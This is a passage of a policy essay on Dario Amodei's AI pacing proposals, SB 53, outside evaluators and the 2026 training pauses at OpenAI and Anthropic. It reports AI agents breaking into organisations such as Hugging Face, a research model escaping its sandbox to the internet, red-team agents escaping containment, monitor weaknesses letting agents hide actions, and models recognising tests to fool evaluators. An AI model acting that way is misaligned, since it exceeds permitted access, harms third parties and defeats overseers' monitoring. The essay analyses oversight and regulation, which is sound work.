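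SB 53 gives companies another reason to put as little as possible in their frameworks. It penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises to scan every model before release can be fined for skipping one, a risk it could avoid by not making the promise.

This is understandable, but it weakens the race to the top. If the voluntary policy is the stricter of the two, a company's best promises are also the hardest to enforce. SB 53 does forbid materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but a company can change its voluntary policy and then describe the new version truthfully.

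### Why Amodei asked for more

By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought that disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he gives another reason, besides the race to the top, for having wanted disclosure first. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have required a lot of useless work and missed the real risks. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write precise rules. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois.

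He now considered the dangers clear enough to regulate, mainly because of Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. He didn't credit the disclosure laws with revealing this.

Amodei models the next step on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release or have it withdrawn. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's accompanying proposal, which would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators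 would stop companies from shopping around for the most lenient one.

Unlike disclosure, a power to block releases could buy time. An American company whose model failed its test would have to wait, and so would any competitor whose model failed. But the proposal blocks only deployment, and the company can already be using a finished model internally to build the next one by the time anyone tests it. The delay would help interpretability researchers most if they could study the blocked model and the company didn't train a stronger one in the meantime.

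Amodei doesn't mention interpretability in his proposals for safety regulation. That fits his 2025 view that it was too early to require it, but the omission makes the tests for loss of control less convincing. A model that recognises a test can fool outside evaluators too, unless they can examine its internals, which the EU code at least allows.

Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but in September Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He gave this as a reason to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

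The laws he supported have the same weakness. Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework, carries out the assessments described in it, and summarises the results. The company can be penalised for a false summary, but the summary won't include assessments it never planned.

### Whether such rules protect the leading companies

When the June essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Established companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than newcomers can, and the head of a leading AI company has an obvious interest in rules that would be expensive for his competitors.

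The accusation that regulation protects large companies from competitors is weak for disclosure laws. Under SB 53, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue has only light reporting duties, such as publishing a model's release date, languages and intended uses, though it must also report critical incidents. The EU code allows simpler compliance for small companies. The industry's efforts to weaken the New York bill suggest that many technology companies saw it as a burden rather than as protection from competitors.

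Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, if they either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A well-funded newcomer could therefore face the full requirements before it had sold anything. The cost of testing probably wouldn't stop it. A hypothetical $10 million evaluation would take 1% of a newcomer's $1 billion research budget and 0.1% of the budget of a competitor ten times its size.

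Delaying a new model would hurt a newcomer more than an established company, because the established company can keep selling its old model and the newcomer may have nothing else to sell. Officials could also favour particular companies, and Amodei accepts that the power to block models needs safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

If a future law required companies to inspect their models' internals, Anthropic would have a further advantage. It has more experience using interpretability tools on its own products than a new competitor would probably have, and in 2025 it said it wanted to make interpretability a commercial advantage. Its methods might well become the legal standard, because SB 53 already requires companies to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the leading companies largely decide what those are.

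That is a good reason to have someone else set the standard, and to judge tools by how many planted flaws they find rather than by whose method they use, but it doesn't justify doing without inspections. Airlines and aircraft makers also benefit when safety rules keep out careless competitors, and the rules still make passengers safer.

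## Whether leading companies have slowed down

Amodei's 2025 plan depends on a leading company giving up some of its lead. He doubted that companies could do this, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down more than once. They paused parts of their training, withheld finished models and postponed a new one. The training pauses lasted days or weeks, and most followed incidents in which AI agents had accessed computers or networks without permission. The companies spent most of the paused time on security. Google, one of their closest competitors, kept releasing new models.

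### Pledges that depended on competitors

Both companies had earlier made their safety promises depend on what competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, so that it could relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

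Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to Amodei's premise that only someone with a lead can slow down, but he meant a lead over China. In November 2026 he wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a few months don't count as a significant lead, the new policy would hardly ever make Anthropic pause. Even if interpretability researchers found clear signs of danger inside a model, a close competitor would still be a reason to carry on.

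### What the companies stopped, and why

Going by those policies, neither company looked likely to stop anything in 2026. The table lists the main decisions they nevertheless made after July.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Stated use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments, summer | Claude breaks into three organisations during tests | Several weeks | Real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes |
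| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | More monitoring, study of misaligned behaviour |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model gets onto the internet | 11 days | Finding and closing escape routes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unauthorised behaviour | No end date | Weighing the model's abilities against that behaviour |
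| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run, November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, better alignment |

Anthropic came closest to Amodei's 2025 plan in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The website Freedom Bunker (2026), in a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, quotes him as saying that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. So Anthropic, which believed it was several months ahead, gave up roughly two months of its lead. But it had already built the model, and it withheld it because of a skill found in testing, not because of a gap in anyone's understanding of the model.

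The summer pauses began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* adds that OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the break-in.

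OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Heath (2026) reports in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him the company was using the hold to study "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. Unlike a pause, this is a lasting burden, and a competitor that monitors less doesn't bear it.

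Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. It stopped letting outsiders test the hacking skills of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time it disclosed the pause at the end of August.

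Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in those weeks Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic also gave security work to researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before they could leave the security work. This is a better design for a slowdown than a fixed number of weeks, because the work ends only when it has achieved a specific result.

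OpenAI paused frontier training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their closed environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors.

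Eleven days was enough time to make some useful repairs, but not to be certain they worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a review from earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the patches.

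OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. The company's own researchers had raised concerns about the model, and OpenAI gave up a planned October release. But it can still use the model to build its successor, as with any blocked release. Freedom Bunker reports that in November, people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything they had put on sale.

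### What the time was worth to interpretability

None of the reported triggers came from looking inside a model. Outsiders noticed one break-in, Anthropic found others by reviewing its records, and OpenAI's September incident was a containment failure. Most of the work was on monitoring, sandboxes and software flaws.

That may well have been the right order. An agent that can escape through a misconfigured network is an immediate problem, and developers can fix the network without understanding the agent's features. The 2025 argument assumed that developers most lacked insight into their models, but the incidents of 2026 showed that they also lacked good security and sometimes didn't read their own logs. Interpretability is more relevant to why the agents behaved as they did, and whether they still have the same inclinations under better security.

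The November delay comes closer to the original idea, because Amodei says no incident caused it. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January "primarily" to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief would want to copy) and the quality of its alignment. Interpretability could help with alignment, but Amodei didn't tie the length of the delay to any interpretability result. He said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

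In the optimistic case described earlier, where research runs 1.9 times faster, interpretability needs about eight extra months. The six-week delay is about a sixth of that, and about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. At the recent rate of progress, Epoch's index rises by only 1.6 points in six weeks, and Epoch treats two models within one point of each other as equal. Amodei calls the delay "substantial" given how close the companies are to one another. It is a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it gives interpretability research little of the extra time it needs.

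Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One person replied to Amodei on X that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting this as moral restraint. Anthropic had disclosed in its stock-market prospectus in late October that it was postponing the run by more than a month to protect the weights. This counts against the accusation, because a company that invents reasons in a prospectus risks being sued by its investors. Even so, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the chips and data would have been ready in November.

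Heath had suggested in August that investors might punish a publicly traded company for a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay about the delay. Careful investors had already known about the postponement for a month, which weakens this evidence, but the rise still suggests that a company can talk about slowing down without frightening its shareholders.

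### From the employees' letter to Amodei's proposals

The word "pacing" came into wide use with a letter that employees of AI companies published in July 2026. It asked the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown rather than to begin one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, and that some people in the industry thought the later training pauses were a direct result. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible "success story" for the letter and hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of anything.

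The letter may have made it easier for managers to stop, but the break-ins are a simpler explanation for the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work closely related to what had gone wrong after its own agents had attacked somebody.

In September Amodei took up the employees' word. He had become worried that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and he thought Hugging Face had been lucky that its attackers weren't more capable. Within six to twelve months, he wrote, a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He defined pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. His plan had three steps:

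1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
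3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compares these embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Embedding evaluators could also give outsiders the look inside the models that interpretability research needs.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns this plan into five principles for legislation. Some details here come from press accounts of the essay.

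1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks before each frontier training run and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test models and can block a release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires what Anthropic and OpenAI have promised voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A new frontier model has to wait before it can help improve its successors.
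5. **Pacing.** Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The largest gap in the 2025 plan was that it contained nothing that would make an American company slow down. Amodei now wants Congress to do that, and he wants states to be free to go further. He also still wants stricter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, as La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* confirms.

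The fifth principle still leaves open how much understanding is enough. Somebody has to decide how much safety must improve for a given gain in capability. One possible measure is the detection rate on planted flaws, and a law that used it would finally tie the pace of development to what interpretability can do. Amodei does count interpretability as part of the answer, writing that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", as well as on careful training and a willingness to hold the model back.

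### How much a waiting period would slow things down

The waiting period is the most specific of the proposals. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted 14. During those 14 days, Anthropic's staff can't use a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, though they can use it for safety work.

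A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose a company needs c days to build its next model with the help of its newest one, and the newest one makes research r times as fast as the model before it. If the newest model has to wait w days, the older one does w/r days' worth of the work in the meantime. The whole job then takes

c + w(1 − 1/r) days,

unless the older model finishes before the wait is over. The table shows the result if the job would take 90 days without a wait.

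| Waiting period | New model 1.5 times as fast | New model 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 95 days | 99 days |
| 60 days | 110 days | 130 days |
| 90 days | 120 days | 150 days |

Anthropic's own rule would thus slow development by 5 to 10%, and the longest wait Amodei proposes would add between a third and two-thirds to development time. The same wait slows development more as self-improvement speeds up. If a new model could build its successor in five days, working three times as fast as the older model, a 14-day wait during which the older model kept working would nearly triple the time, to a little over 14 days.

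Making the wait longer would then achieve almost nothing, because the older model could do the whole job by itself in 15 days. A law meant to prevent runaway self-improvement would also have to limit what companies do with models whose waiting period has ended.

The exemption for safety work may help interpretability more than the delay does. For two weeks, or three months under the proposed law, a company could use its best AI researcher only for safety work. That is one way to use a lead for interpretability, since safety teams would get the strongest AI assistants first. But safety work and capability work are hard to separate, because a method that shows why a model fails at a task will often help developers make it succeed.

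### Whether anyone can measure the pace

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. On a ChinaTalk podcast in September, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. The best attempt so far justifies his doubt. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models relied on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which in turn has to trust that Anthropic showed it the relevant evidence.

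On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up in intelligence. Altman and Brockman would measure these steps with perplexity and other tests, and they describe perplexity as their closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

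Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as picking at random from four options each time. If the probability is one-half, the perplexity is 2, so lower is better.

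Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the text. But it captures little of what models gain from reinforcement learning, which doesn't train them to predict what somebody wrote. A model could become much better at hacking or AI research with little change in its perplexity. There is also no obvious human score to compare it with, since people don't assign probabilities to the next word as they read.

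A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of progress. An evaluator with access to a company's logs could see when a model finished training, who used it and for what. The evaluator would still have to judge whether the model advanced the frontier and whether a project counted as safety work, but auditors are used to making such judgments about particular cases.

### Asking America to slow down and pull ahead

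Amodei wants American companies to slow down and the United States to stay further ahead of China. The two aims are arithmetically compatible, since slowing down uses up some of the lead and chip controls restore it. He argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks Amodei could safely go further.

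The conflict is political, because the third step needs help from the Chinese government, which the chip controls are meant to keep behind. Beijing has already called the plan a Cold War script. The formal models suggest that the combination is sensible if China was never going to cooperate, but harmful if it might have.

There are small signs that some cooperation can survive the controls. After the American and Chinese presidents met in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. The hotline falls far short of an agreement to limit the pace of AI development, but it would help each side tell an accident from an attack.

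### Who gains from pacing, and who checks

David Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he nonetheless describes the September plan as a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise whenever they get in its way. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

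Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose enormous fines. Evaluators whom a company invites have no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

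So far, auditors have been more independent than this would suggest. METR and Redwood published embarrassing weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and said they hadn't verified the repairs. About two weeks before Anthropic called for slower progress, METR also reported that the company was developing models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR can only publish critical reports; it can't stop a training run.

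Mowshowitz has a different complaint about the same commitment, which he thought excellent when Anthropic made it and OpenAI followed. He finds that neither company has given evaluators an employee's full access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. If that property includes model internals or training methods, evaluators will be least able to do the work that interpretability most needs from them.

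Karpf also accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself. That criticism applies more to the September essay than to the November one, in which Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and asks for government testing that can block a release. Not all of his proposals would favour Anthropic. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader most, since a follower's new model may not advance the frontier and could be used immediately. Anthropic would gain from such a rule only when another company was ahead.

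Some critics fear the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He expects the established companies to write the rules and then shut out newcomers. It is hard to answer both his objection and Karpf's, because Karpf's remedy is a stronger state. Both could be right that whoever holds the power needs someone else to watch them.

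David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, said Amodei has no business running Anthropic if he truly thinks frontier AI could end humanity. Amodei's usual answer is that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. That answer is consistent, but any developer can give it, including the ones he worries about.

### Whether it is enough

People who want a pause consider all this far too little. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would forbid the training run that Anthropic postponed until January. Mowshowitz, who supports most of Amodei's principles but wants much more caution, doubts that testing and auditing will constrain the companies. The large companies already test their models and let outsiders test them, so a law requiring tests has to specify what happens when a model fails. Mowshowitz grants that good management and moderate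 caution are largely enough for today's systems, but doesn't think Amodei has shown that they will be enough for later ones.

He describes Anthropic's conduct as mixed. Sometimes the company does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes it doesn't, and sometimes events leave it little choice. What happened in autumn 2026 supports this description. Ten days after calling for slower progress, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol a few minutes later. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models to date, with Mythos limited to approved organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, who manages products for the company's research.

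By the end of the month Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and had delayed full internal use of one model. It had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment and security, with more than a hundred to follow. These measures are more serious than a six-week delay, because they change what the company does between training runs. Amodei says the staff have already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, which is a good use of their time but also suggests that the company had many issues to fix.

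### Who else slowed down

Rival executives quickly agreed in principle. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported Altman's support on the day the September essay appeared. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, also responded favourably. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but said other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

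OpenAI's agreement has gone furthest. It matched the promise about evaluators, and it paused in September at what it called a competitive cost. In November it proposed common standards among developers rather than a law. This is looser than Amodei's proposal, but OpenAI did recognise that a company shouldn't lose ground for being cautious. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, but they didn't announce a new delay.

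Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told the companies to police themselves without a cartel or anyone's permission. He also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat (September 2026). In August, Meta had disclosed that a mistake in a test let Muse onto the internet, where it hacked another company. OpenAI and Anthropic had also had recent incidents.

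In September Google also admitted, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. The same month, a Google manager, Logan Kilpatrick, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was postponing its next run. Google may have taken precautions that it didn't publicise, but its releases show that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its rivals.

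Chinese developers didn't follow either. They released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The new limits on rented chips, rather than caution, caused the delays that Zhipu and Moonshot were expecting at the end of the year.

President Trump, the one person who could have extended the slowdown across the United States, called the idea a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk. But he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies on 29 September, and Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord doesn't require Google or anyone else to wait, and the Associated Press (September 2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police".
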